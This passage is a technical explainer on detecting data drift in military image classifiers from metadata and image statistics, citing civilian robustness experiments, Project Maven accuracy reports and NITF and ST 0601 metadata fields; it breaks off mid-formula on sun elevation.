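# Detecting data drift in deployed military image classifiers from metadata and image statistics

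## What is data drift in a military image classifier, and why watch the inputs?

Data drift is a change in the distribution of the data a machine-learning model receives in service, relative to the data it was trained on. "Distribution" here means the share of pictures from each sensor, time of day, angle and kind of ground. If developers train an image classifier on sharp summer pictures of desert airfields and its users then give it hazy winter pictures of forest roads, the distribution has changed. The classifier's accuracy may fall, often with no sign in the output. A drift monitor is software that compares incoming pictures with the training pictures and raises an alert when the two differ too much. Armed forces publish little about the monitors they use, so much of the measured evidence comes from civilian aerial and satellite imagery and from medical imaging.

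### What a classifier's test score covers

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "tank", "truck" and "neither". The scores add up to one. The class with the highest score becomes the label, and users commonly read that score as the model's confidence. A satellite scene is too large for a single label, so software usually cuts it into small tiles, or a related kind of model, an object detector, finds and labels each object. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes such a system in use at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images for the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

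Developers train a classifier by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the ones supplied. They then test it on pictures they kept out of training and count how many it labels correctly. According to *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), the test pictures traditionally come from the same dataset as the training pictures. The two sets therefore tend to share the same sensors, seasons and places. A test score of 95% estimates the classifier's accuracy only on pictures of that kind.

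A classifier can make many more errors on images from a new source. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks on one public collection of civilian aerial scenes and tested them on a second, using only the classes that both share. The weakest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% on held-out pictures from the first collection to 84.4% on the second, while the strongest network's fell from 98.8% to 91.5%. The gap between these two networks was less than one percentage point on the first collection and about seven on the second. The collections differ in geography and in how the pictures were taken, and the experiment does not separate the effects of those differences.

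Choosing a more robust model gives only limited protection against drift. In *EarthShift*, a civilian benchmark of Earth observation models, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) found that no model was the most robust to every type of shift.

### The missile recogniser that Simpson described

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target recogniser. It performed well at first, on data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles at a near-vertical angle. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The main source for this case is Defense One's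 *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air Force Magazine (2021) listed in its 13 December digest.

This is one official's spoken account. Defense One doesn't report the number of pictures, the accuracy in the first condition or how a scene with several missiles was scored. The number of missiles per scene and the sensor changed along with the angle, so the poor result can't be attributed to the angle alone. Civilian experiments that vary angle or resolution separately are a better guide to the size of each effect. The claim has also become stronger in retelling. A 2026 Air Force Times article places the 25% figure "in real conditions", while Defense One describes a test.

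The same article cites Pentagon figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures show the same trend as Simpson's, but they also lack details of the test.

Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. If Simpson's 90% was the recogniser's average confidence, which seems the natural reading, its confidence was about 65 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

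Civilian models can go wrong by as much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifying layer to each of 16 image models using clean satellite and aerial pictures, then added five grades of artificial cloud to the test pictures. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean pictures to 0.34 at the third grade and 0.15 at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole picture. Almost every model became overconfident, and more so as the cloud thickened. At the fifth grade the average gap between confidence and accuracy ran from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the model. The cloud was synthetic, and full cover is an extreme case, but the result undermines an obvious safeguard, sending only low-confidence pictures to a human. Lehmann and colleagues tested that kind of rule, and it could not screen out the confidently wrong labels, so operators need a warning that does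 not depend on the classifier's own confidence.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write X for a picture and Y for its right label. P(X, Y) is then the probability of meeting a given picture together with a given label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software library that analyses and monitors image data, sorts drift by which of four distributions changes between training and deployment. P(X) describes how often each sort of picture turns up, and P(Y) describes how often each class does. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the picture, and P(X|Y) is the range of appearances within a class.

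In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. DataEval gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. The correct label for a truck is the same in fog, but few of the training images showed trucks in those conditions. A new sensor or a steeper viewing angle has the same effect.

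Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, so the classes become more or less frequent but each looks as it did before. Suppose that half the tiles in training and testing show a missile launcher, and that the classifier is right on 95% of launchers and 95% of everything else. Of the tiles it labels "launcher", 95% are launchers. Suppose it is then used on a region where only 1% of tiles show a launcher. Among 10,000 tiles, it finds 95 of the 100 launchers but also mislabels 5% of the other 9,900 tiles as launchers, which adds 495 false finds. Only 95 of its 590 launcher labels, or 16%, are right. Overall accuracy is still 95%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, and the analysts who check the finds would waste most of their time. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(Y|X) can change under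 label shift, and it does here, because a tile that looks like a launcher is now much less likely to be one.

Concept drift means that the right label for a given picture has changed since training, so P(Y|X) in deployment differs from P(Y|X) in training. DataEval's examples are a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in a different one, changes in labelling standards, and changes in an adversary's behaviour. If an enemy starts to set out convincing dummy launchers, a picture that would once have been correctly labelled "launcher" may now need the label "decoy". DataEval's formula keeps P(X) fixed, but the right labels and the look of the pictures can change together.

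An input monitor cannot detect concept drift if P(X) stays the same. It can usually detect label shift, because a different mix of classes produces a different mix of pictures, but it may be unable to identify the change as label shift. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, nobody can tell label shift from covariate shift using the data alone. DataEval's *Drift* also points out that real changes are often mixtures. In the Simpson case, the new sensor and angle changed P(X), and the larger number of missiles may have changed P(Y) as well.

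### Why monitors watch the inputs

The direct way to notice that a classifier is failing is to count its mistakes, which requires knowing the right answers. Benchmark datasets include them, but in operations an analyst has to re-examine the picture, or another sensor or a patrol has to confirm what was there. That may take weeks for a vehicle deep in hostile territory, and it never happens for most pictures.

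Routine human confirmation catches only some of a classifier's errors. The soldiers at Fort Liberty checked the object that the program had proposed, which can expose a false target but not a tank that the program missed. A classifier that has drifted may well fail by missing things. In DataEval, counting errors against true labels is a separate capability from drift detection. According to DataEval, catching a model that is confidently wrong requires true labels, because a detector that monitors the model's uncertainty will miss that failure.

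Metadata and pixels, by contrast, arrive with every image. The metadata record which sensor took the image, when and where, the ground sample distance (the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels) and the off-nadir angle (the angle between the line of sight and straight down). Software can compute image statistics such as mean brightness, contrast and sharpness from the pixels. Neither the metadata nor the statistics require labels. In Simpson's test, the sensor and the viewing angle differed from the earlier data before the recogniser had labelled any new pictures, so a monitor tracking both could have raised an alert straight away.

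An input monitor could not have predicted the 25%, because it measures how much the images have changed, which has no fixed relationship to accuracy. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* warns against distrusting a model at every sign of drift, because some drift doesn't affect performance and a good model can handle some novelty.

### Testing a batch and scoring a single image

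A monitor compares incoming images with a reference set, which is a collection of images, usually from training or validation, that represents the conditions the classifier was developed for. It tests the incoming images in groups, each called a batch or window. According to DataEval, a biased or unrepresentative reference set gives the monitor a faulty baseline. For example, if the reference set leaves out winter images, the monitor will raise an alert every winter, even if the classifier does well on those images.

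Batch testing checks whether the mix of incoming images has changed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores each image by how much it differs from the training data, so that the system can reject it or pass it to a person. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, justifies OOD detection on the grounds that deep networks tend to do well on data from the training distribution and worse on other data.

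Batch tests and OOD scores each miss things that the other catches. If off-nadir angles in the reference set are spread evenly from 0 to 45 degrees, and every angle in a new batch lies between 40 and 45, no single image is unusual, because the training data contain many like it, but the batch plainly differs from the reference set. If three corrupted frames arrive among five hundred normal ones, a batch test will probably miss them because the normal frames dilute the signal, while an OOD score can pick out each of the three.

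Batch testing also takes time. Almansour and Tonguz separate the wait for enough images to fill a window from the computation time. At one image a minute, a window of 64 takes a little over an hour to fill, and the classifier labels all 64 images in the meantime. That delay may be too long for a small drone that needs to respond quickly, but it hardly matters for slow changes, such as a change of season or an ageing sensor.

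### The monitoring loop

DataEval recommends starting drift detection as soon as a model enters operational use, and testing every batch of images, or statistical samples if images arrive too fast to test every batch. The monitor then repeats the same five steps.

1. Record. For each incoming image the system stores the chosen metadata and image statistics, say the off-nadir angle and the mean brightness.
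2. Compare. When the batch is complete, software sets its values against those of the reference set, often with a two-sample test, which is a statistical test of whether two sets of observations could come from the same distribution.
3. Threshold. Developers decide in advance how large a difference counts. A strict limit catches small shifts and also produces false alarms, which are alerts raised although nothing has changed beyond ordinary sampling variation.
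4. Alert. If the difference passes the limit, the monitor notifies someone, preferably with the quantity that moved: "off-nadir angle, reference median 15 degrees, this batch 38" is more use to an operator than a bare warning light.
5. Respond. Operators may send the batch to human analysts or stop relying on the classifier for that sensor, while developers obtain true labels for a sample of the images and measure whether accuracy has in fact dropped.

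## Which collection conditions change a classifier's accuracy, and by how much?

A drift monitor records facts about each image, and the most useful facts to record are the conditions that make the classifier less accurate when they change. Comparisons between whole image collections are weak evidence of which conditions matter, because the sensor, place, season and processing all change at once. Experiments that keep the scene the same and vary one condition, or close to one, are more useful. Most public experiments of this kind are civilian, and the most careful ones involve buildings and solar panels instead of vehicles.

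A classifier's score can fall under new conditions because the images are harder for any model, as when a tower hides the houses behind it, or because they are unlike the images it was trained on. Training on similar images can fix the second problem but does little about the first. A drift monitor responds only to unfamiliar images, so if hard images are common in its reference set, a batch of them will raise no alert even though the classifier does badly on them. Researchers can separate the two causes by training a second model on the new conditions and comparing its score with that of the original.

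Several of the experiments below report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's finds that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that it finds). With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. A model that finds half of the objects and makes no false detections scores 0.67.

### Resolution

Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing*, separated the effects of resolution, image provider and geography on a classifier that recognises rooftop solar panels. They used a public collection of about 28,000 panels in France and neighbouring countries, which includes pictures of more than 8,000 panels from both Google and IGN, the French state mapping agency. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-classifying network, on Google pictures downsampled to a ground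 sample distance (GSD) of 20 cm. The network scored an F1 of 0.98 on held-out pictures of the same kind.

In the resolution test, the network's F1 fell to 0.89 on Google images at their original ground sample distance (GSD) of 10 cm. It missed 19% of the panels, up from 1%, but produced almost no false positives. Accuracy fell even though these images were more detailed than the training images. One likely reason is that a panel spans twice as many pixels in each direction at 10 cm as at 20 cm. A monitor should therefore treat a finer GSD as a change, just as it does a coarser one.

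### Off-nadir angle

The best public data on viewing angle come from *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019). On 22 December 2009, the commercial satellite WorldView-2 photographed the same 665 square kilometres in and around Atlanta 27 times during a single five-minute pass, at off-nadir angles from 7.8 to 54 degrees. The sun, the weather and the buildings hardly changed during the pass, so the angle and direction of view account for nearly all the differences between the images. Steep views matter in practice. After Hurricane Maria, the first public high-resolution, cloud-free satellite image of San Juan had an off-nadir angle of 51.9 degrees.

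The task was to outline buildings, which is harder than labeling a tile. An outline counted as correct if its overlap with the true outline was more than half the total area the two covered. Weir and colleagues sorted the views into three bands and trained versions of the TernausNet network on each band and on all three together. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Test views | Trained on all angles | Trained up to 25° | Trained on 25–40° | Trained from 40° up |
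|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 25–40° | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 40° and over | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The model trained on near-overhead views scored 0.59 on such views and 0.04 on the steepest ones, a loss of 0.55. The model trained on the steepest views scored only 0.27 on them. About 0.32 of the loss therefore comes from steep views being harder, and the other 0.23 from the first model not having trained on them. In steep views, roofs appear shifted from the ground beneath them, and tall buildings hide others that the model cannot detect however much it is trained.

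A model can also do badly on easy pictures if it wasn't trained on similar viewing angles. The version trained on the steepest views scored only 0.13 on near-overhead pictures, which are the easiest in the set. Training on all angles removed most of this effect, but a large gap in scores remained between overhead and steep views.

The size of the loss depended on the network. Weir and colleagues divided each network's score on unfamiliar angles by the score of the same kind of network trained on those angles. This ratio averaged 42% for TernausNet and 78% for Mask R-CNN, a general-purpose network. TernausNet was therefore more sensitive to a change of view, although it scored higher overall when both networks were trained on all angles (0.43 against 0.29).

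More oblique views have coarser resolution, with the width of ground covered by each pixel rising from 0.46 m at 7.8 degrees to 1.67 m at 54 degrees. To test whether this caused the losses, Weir and colleagues reduced every image to 1.67 m and repeated the training and testing. The average F1 fell only from 0.43 to 0.41, so angle and lighting caused most of the decline, not resolution. This is consistent with the solar-panel result, because the Atlanta training and test images had the same coarse resolution, while Kasmi and colleagues tested a mismatch between the two. The Atlanta result may not apply to vehicles, since a car covers far fewer pixels than a building. Weir and colleagues note that their result conflicts with earlier work in which detectors identified small vehicles better after software had sharpened the images.

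### Depression angle and "operating conditions"

Radar engineers usually report the depression angle, the angle between the horizontal and the line of sight down to the target. On flat ground, a depression angle of 17 degrees corresponds to an off-nadir angle of about 73 degrees. The standard public test of how depression angle affects accuracy uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of radar images of military vehicles that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored in the 1990s.

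Researchers in automatic target recognition divide tests by "operating conditions", meaning the state of the sensor, the surroundings and the target. Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. In the usual MSTAR version, developers train on ten vehicle types seen at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on the same types at 15 degrees. Under extended operating conditions, at least one condition differs substantially from training. For instance, the test images may be taken at 30 degrees or show vehicles with different equipment fitted. Simpson's recogniser failed when the sensor and the angle were both new, which this field would call extended operating conditions.

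Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, reported about 99% accuracy for their network under standard conditions and about 96% at 30 degrees, a much smaller loss than in Atlanta. But the 30-degree test had only four vehicle types, which are easier to tell apart than ten, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the angle. MSTAR is also an old and orderly collection, and a high score on it is weak evidence that a network can classify vehicles in woods or towns.

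Many extended conditions concern the target, and image metadata don't record them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, mentions that the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, estimated in an interview with Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". A monitor that tracks only sensor, angle and time would miss such changes to the target.

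### Sun angle and time of day

The Atlanta pictures provide some evidence on the effect of sunlight, even though the sun barely moved while the satellite took them. The sun is low in the southern sky on a December morning in Atlanta, so north-facing views show the sunlit sides of buildings and south-facing views show the shaded sides. Weir and colleagues found that models trained on north-facing views did particularly poorly on south-facing ones. They suggest that shadows make some directions inherently harder, though they also mention the smaller training set as a possible cause. Two pictures with the same off-nadir angle can therefore differ considerably in difficulty, and a monitor that records the angle without the view's compass direction and the sun's position will miss the difference.

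*Probing the lighting sensitivity of image encoders with repeat drone imagery* describes an experiment in which researchers photographed one site by drone at three times in a single day. They estimated the height of its plants from embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each image, and removed in steps the part of the embeddings that varied mainly with the light. The height estimates held steady until more than 80% of that variation was gone, then became much worse. Most of the lighting variation was irrelevant to the task, but the last fraction carried useful cues about texture and colour.

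This experiment on plant height shows that light can change a network's embeddings in ways that have little bearing on the answer. A monitor that compares embeddings may therefore raise alerts over a harmless change in light. The experiment doesn't involve classification or measure how much accuracy a model loses between morning and afternoon.

### Season and weather

In Lehmann and colleagues' synthetic-cloud test, full cloud cover removed most of the models' accuracy. Under most of the simulated shifts and training-set sizes they tried, the models also ranked substantially differently from how they ranked on clean images, so a developer who picks the best model on clear images may not have the best one for a cloudy region. Some of the accuracy loss under cloud occurs because cloud hides the ground, which makes the images harder to classify.

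The effect of season is harder to isolate because foliage, sun height, snow cover and soil moisture all change together between July and January. Some of the available tests also don't measure changes in accuracy. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) trained software to recognise when satellite images came from a different place, period or type of disaster. They measured how well the software detected these changes, not how many errors the changes caused. For snow, the only figure directly relevant to military targets is attributed to Project Maven, and it is weak evidence for reasons given below.

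### Sensor and image provider

Changing the image provider had a far larger effect on the solar-panel classifier than changing the resolution. Kasmi and colleagues tested their network on IGN images of panels that also appear in the Google set. Although these images had the same 20 cm GSD as the training data, F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.46. The network missed 68% of the panels but wrongly reported a panel in only 3% of the images without one. Analysts who check only a classifier's detections would see few mistakes and would not find the panels it missed.

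"Provider" combines several conditions. In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) include the camera, the aircraft or satellite, the processing and the weather on the day, and note that the two pictures of a panel may have been taken on different dates. The experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from any one of these.

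Most of the drop, however, comes from the network's unfamiliarity with IGN pictures. A network trained on Google pictures scored 0.44 on IGN pictures, 0.54 lower than on Google pictures. A network trained on IGN pictures scored 0.88 on them, so they are only somewhat harder than Google's. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 0.10 of the drop and unfamiliarity for 0.44.

Kasmi and colleagues split each picture into details of different sizes and measured which sizes the network depended on. They traced the Google-trained network's failure on IGN pictures to its reliance on very fine detail that Google's pictures contain and IGN's do not. The loss was small in the opposite direction. The IGN-trained network, which had learned without that detail, scored 0.91 on Google pictures, against 0.98 for the network trained on them.

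The recorded GSD was 20 cm in both sets, so a monitor that checked only GSD would have missed the change, even though F1 dropped by half. Recording the provider would have revealed it. A sharpness statistic computed from the pixels might have too, given how the images differed.

Changes to the training recovered some of the lost accuracy. Three widely used methods, which distort the training pictures at random so that a network learns to ignore such distortions, raised F1 on IGN pictures from 0.44 to between 0.46 and 0.51. Blurring the training pictures raised F1 to 0.74 and recovered nearly all the missed panels, but it also increased false detections from 99 to 1,224, so only about three in five of the reported panels were real.

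Satellites also differ in the bands of light they record. *GeoCrossBench* tests how well models perform on images from satellites they were not trained for. The performance of every model tested fell by 5–25% when the test images contained additional bands.

### Geography

The measured effect of location ranges from none to almost total failure. The solar-panel network scored 0.98 on Google pictures from outside France, the same as on those from inside. Kasmi and colleagues caution that this probably understates the effect, because the foreign pictures were taken near the French border, where roofs are presumably much like French ones.

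Models trained on images of Atlanta showed almost no ability to outline buildings in the other cities where Weir and colleagues tested them. The images of those cities came from separate collections, so other conditions may also have differed. Within Atlanta, a steeper viewing angle affected the models' performance more in residential areas than in industrial or urban ones, so the effect of viewing angle can depend on the type of area.

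*MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of pretrained models on five environmental tasks with data from around the world. Pretraining tended to help when there were few labelled examples, but the models still performed poorly in new regions.

How different the ground looks from the training area is a better guide to the risk of lower accuracy than distance on a map. Coordinates capture that difference only indirectly. For example, a network trained in northern France may do well in Belgium and badly in the Alps.

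### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The Atlanta, MSTAR and solar-panel results all date from before 2025 and used networks that are now outdated. Many developers have since moved to foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections and then adapted to a task. Developers could reasonably hope that if the training images covered most of the Earth's surface, fewer new images would differ from them.

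EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner, pairs datasets so that a model can be trained on one and tested on another that differs in time period, geography, scale, sensor or data source. Across eight foundation models for Earth observation and eleven tasks, Doerksen and Kerner report that performance was 15–20% worse on average on the shifted data. The figure on their project page is around 20%. The loss was similar across model sizes, architectures and training methods.

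The Earth observation models were about as robust as general-purpose vision models and models trained only on labelled examples. *GeoCrossBench* similarly found that even the best remote-sensing foundation models did no better than DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Newer models may well be more accurate overall, but these results provide no evidence that they lose less accuracy when conditions change.

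EarthShift doesn't repeat the 2019 and 2023 experiments, so it can't show whether the accuracy losses in those experiments have shrunk. The shifts that Doerksen and Kerner name don't include viewing angle. Their average also combines mild and severe changes, so it isn't a good estimate of the loss to expect from any single condition.

### The figures for Project Maven

The best-known military accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting on Project Maven, which gave about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Later accounts differ on what these figures measure. Air Force Times applies them to "objects" in general and reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Nordot, also citing Bloomberg, applies them to identifying a tank and reports a drop to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary published by the education company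 DeepLearning.AI, also refers to "objects" and specifies that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that the system's success rate dropped elsewhere.

It is safest to say only that Maven correctly identified its targets, possibly only tanks, about 60% of the time in some set of tests. None of these accounts states how many images or which sensors were used, whether a missed tank counted as an error in the same way as a truck labelled "tank", or whether the analysts and the software worked from the same pictures. The fall from 60% to 30% in bad weather is somewhat easier to interpret than the gap between software and humans, because it compares the system with itself. But if the 60% is an average over all conditions, accuracy in clear weather must be higher, and bad weather lowers it by more than 30 percentage points.

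Older figures for Project Maven differ widely, which may be because they were scored differently. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives a figure of about 80% for the first Maven algorithm a week after its combat trials began. That algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. A Lawfare review of Manson's book says that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, because an algorithm that finds 80% of the vehicles in a video can still be wrong in most of its detections if it raises enough false ones.

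According to a summary of Manson's book in the review *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The summary includes no details of the test, and the models probably date from several years ago. Air Force Times was still quoting the 2024 figures in 2026, and no later official accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public.

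### Ranking the conditions by measured effect

The table orders the controlled changes by the share of the original score that the model kept. The building and solar-panel results are F1 scores and the others are accuracies, so small differences in the last column are not meaningful.

| Change | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-overhead views to 40° off-nadir or more (Weir and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.04 | 7% |
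| Clear pictures to full synthetic cloud (Lehmann and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.15 | 18% |
| One image provider to another (Kasmi and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Near-overhead views to 25–40° off-nadir (Weir and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.32 | 54% |
| GSD of 20 cm to 10 cm (Kasmi and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 91% |
| Radar depression angle of about 15° to 30° (Chen and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 97% |
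| France to neighbouring countries (Kasmi and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% |

Steep viewing angles and heavy cloud reduce accuracy most, followed by a change of sensor or provider. A modest change of resolution has a much smaller effect. Angle still has a larger effect than provider after allowing for how difficult the new images are. On the steepest views, the network trained on overhead images scored about 15% as high as one trained for those views. On IGN images, the network trained on Google images scored half as high as one trained for IGN images. Nobody ran the equivalent comparison for cloud.

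The ranking of conditions depends on how much each experiment changed them. Halving the GSD is a small change, and going from 30 cm to 3 m would presumably reduce accuracy much more. Geography has no fixed rank because the accuracy loss ranged from none across the French border to nearly total between Atlanta and the other cities in that test. Season and time of day can't be ranked without a controlled before-and-after measurement of accuracy.

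A developer who can monitor only a few quantities should therefore start with off-nadir angle, cloud cover, and the identity of the sensor and provider, then add GSD. The developer should also record location and sun position, which takes little extra effort, but the evidence for any particular alert limit on them is weak.

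## What can a monitor measure about each image?

A monitor usually reads off-nadir angle, sensor identity, ground sample distance (GSD) and sun position from the metadata that the sensor or its processing software writes into the image file. It computes image statistics from the pixels. Metadata can be wrong or missing, and an image statistic can change because the ground is different, even when the sensor works properly. A monitor that uses both can check one against the other. Embeddings are a third kind of measurement and belong with the methods for comparing batches.

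### Metadata in still images

US and NATO forces exchange still images in the National Imagery Transmission Format (NITF), which stores an image together with header fields that describe it. According to the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's page *History of NITFS*, the Joint BIIF Profile has replaced the US standard MIL-STD-2500C and its NATO counterpart as the document that defines the current version, NITF 2.1. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2500 Revision C Notice 3* (2021) made MIL-STD-2500C inactive, though some software manuals still cite it.

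Many of the fields a drift monitor needs are in extensions, which are optional blocks of extra fields in a file. Esri's *NITF NCDRD raster type*, a manual page for mapping software, lists the fields that the software reads from commercial satellite images, including the sensor name, the time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), an approximate position, the mean GSD, the percentage of the image under cloud, the off-nadir angle, and the sun's elevation and azimuth (its compass direction). The documentation of OSSIM (2018), an open-source imaging library, also lists fields for ground cover and snow depth, which could help distinguish a change of season from a change of sensor.

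Each of these fields holds one value for a whole scene, but the classifier usually works on small tiles. If cloud covers 20% of a scene, some tiles may be completely white while most are clear. Heavy cloud severely reduces accuracy, so a monitor needs an estimate of cloud cover for each tile, which it can compute only from the pixels.

The angle fields need checking before anyone relies on them. Esri describes the off-nadir field, in a single sentence, as both an angle from the vertical at the target and an angle from the horizontal. A line of sight at 30 degrees under the first definition is at 60 under the second. Esri's *NITF raster type*, from the manual for another of its products, gives the azimuth of the view as the source of the satellite's elevation. That may be only an error in the manual, but a developer can check quickly by reading the fields of a few images whose geometry is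 known.

### Ground sample distance and viewing angle

Valenzuela and Reyes (2019), in *Comparative Study of the Different Versions of the General Image Quality Equation*, give the GSD at right angles to the line of sight as

GSD = (p / f) × R

where p is the pixel pitch (the spacing of the detector's elements), f is the focal length and R is the distance from the sensor to the ground. Take a satellite at 500 km with a pitch of 8 micrometres and a focal length of 8 m. Looking straight down, its GSD is (0.000008 / 8) × 500,000 = 0.50 m.

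If the view tilts by 30 degrees, the distance to flat ground grows to 500 / cos 30° = 577 km, so the GSD across the direction of view rises to 0.58 m. Along the direction of view, the line of sight meets the ground at a slant, which spreads the samples further apart. Their spacing is 0.577 m divided by the sine of the elevation angle, here 60 degrees, which gives 0.577 / 0.866 = 0.67 m. The curve of the Earth raises this to about 0.69 m at this altitude.

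The mean GSD field in a NITF file holds the geometric mean of the two spacings, which is 0.62 m in this example. An overhead image with square 0.62 m pixels would have the same value. In the tilted image, a 7 m tank is about 12 pixels long if it lies across the direction of view and 10.5 pixels long if it lies along it. The tank's side is also visible, with one pixel for every 1.15 m of height. A monitor that stores only the mean GSD can't distinguish these two images, so it should also store the off-nadir angle.

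### Metadata in motion video

Drone video carries its metadata in a stream alongside the pictures. The usual standard for this metadata is ST 0601, from the Motion Imagery Standards Board, which writes video standards for the US military, US intelligence agencies and NATO. According to NGA's *Motion Imagery Standards Board (MISB)*, the board's standards apply to any motion-imagery system used in US defence and intelligence.

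West Ridge Systems' *UasDatalinkTag*, part of an open-source software library, lists the items in ST 0601. These items include a time stamp, the name of the active sensor, the sensor's position and altitude, its field of view, the slant range (the straight-line distance to the ground) and the position of the frame's centre. The list has no item for GSD, off-nadir angle or sun angle, so the monitor has to compute all three.

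Suppose a drone's sensor is 4,000 m above sea level, the ground at the frame's centre is at 500 m, and the slant range is 7,000 m. The cosine of the off-nadir angle is (4,000 − 500) / 7,000 = 0.5, so the angle is 60 degrees. If the horizontal field of view is 2 degrees, the frame is 2 × 7,000 × tan 1° = 244 m wide. Dividing that width by 1,920 pixels gives a ground sample distance (GSD) of 0.13 m across the view. The elevation angle is 30 degrees, whose sine is 0.5, so the GSD along the view is 0.25 m.

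An error in any input passes into the result. ST 0601 has one item for altitude above mean sea level and another for height above the ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. The two can differ by up to about 100 m, so confusing them matters little for a drone at 4,000 m but makes the geometry meaningless for one at 120 m. Jamming can also corrupt the position. A monitor can use the standard's items for the number of navigation satellites in view and the source of the position to estimate how reliable the coordinates are.

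Some values in the stream are derived rather than measured. ImpleoTV's *KLV Injector*, the documentation for a product that adds this metadata to video, labels the longitude of the frame's centre as calculated and the ground speed as converted. According to ImpleoTV's *Amend Local Set*, a producer can also correct a value by sending a revised one in the same stream and leaving the original in place. Developers must decide which of the two the monitor reads and apply the same rule to the reference set.

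Equipment also follows different editions of the standard. ImpleoTV's converter sets the version field to 16, while Gremsy's documentation for a drone camera, *Supported KLV keys MISB 0601 full*, lists it as always 8. A field present in one stream may therefore be absent from another.

NGA has also defined a newer format, GIMI, for still and moving images. *OGC Testbed-21 GIMI Baseline Specification Report* (Maso and Julià, 2026) describes version 1.0.0, from October 2024. The format requires time stamps in International Atomic Time and a unique identifier for each piece of content. Producers can store the data that locate an image on the map in a separate "sidecar" file, but anyone who copies the image without that file loses its location.

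### Time of day and the position of the sun

Clock time is a poor variable for a monitor because it resets to zero at midnight. The times 23:00 and 01:00 are two hours apart, but as numbers they differ by 22 and average 12, which is noon. A monitor that compares the mean hour of two batches could therefore fail to distinguish a batch of night images from a batch of midday ones.

The standard remedy is to place the hour t on a circle and store two numbers, sin(2πt/24) and cos(2πt/24). These are −0.26 and 0.97 for 23:00, and 0.26 and 0.97 for 01:00, so the two times are close together. The same method works for the day of the year and for compass directions, where 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours.

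The hour still says little about the light. NITF times are in UTC, and 12:00 UTC is midday in London and 21:00 in Tokyo. Even local noon varies with latitude and season. The sun's elevation captures all of this in one number:

sin(elevation) = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos h

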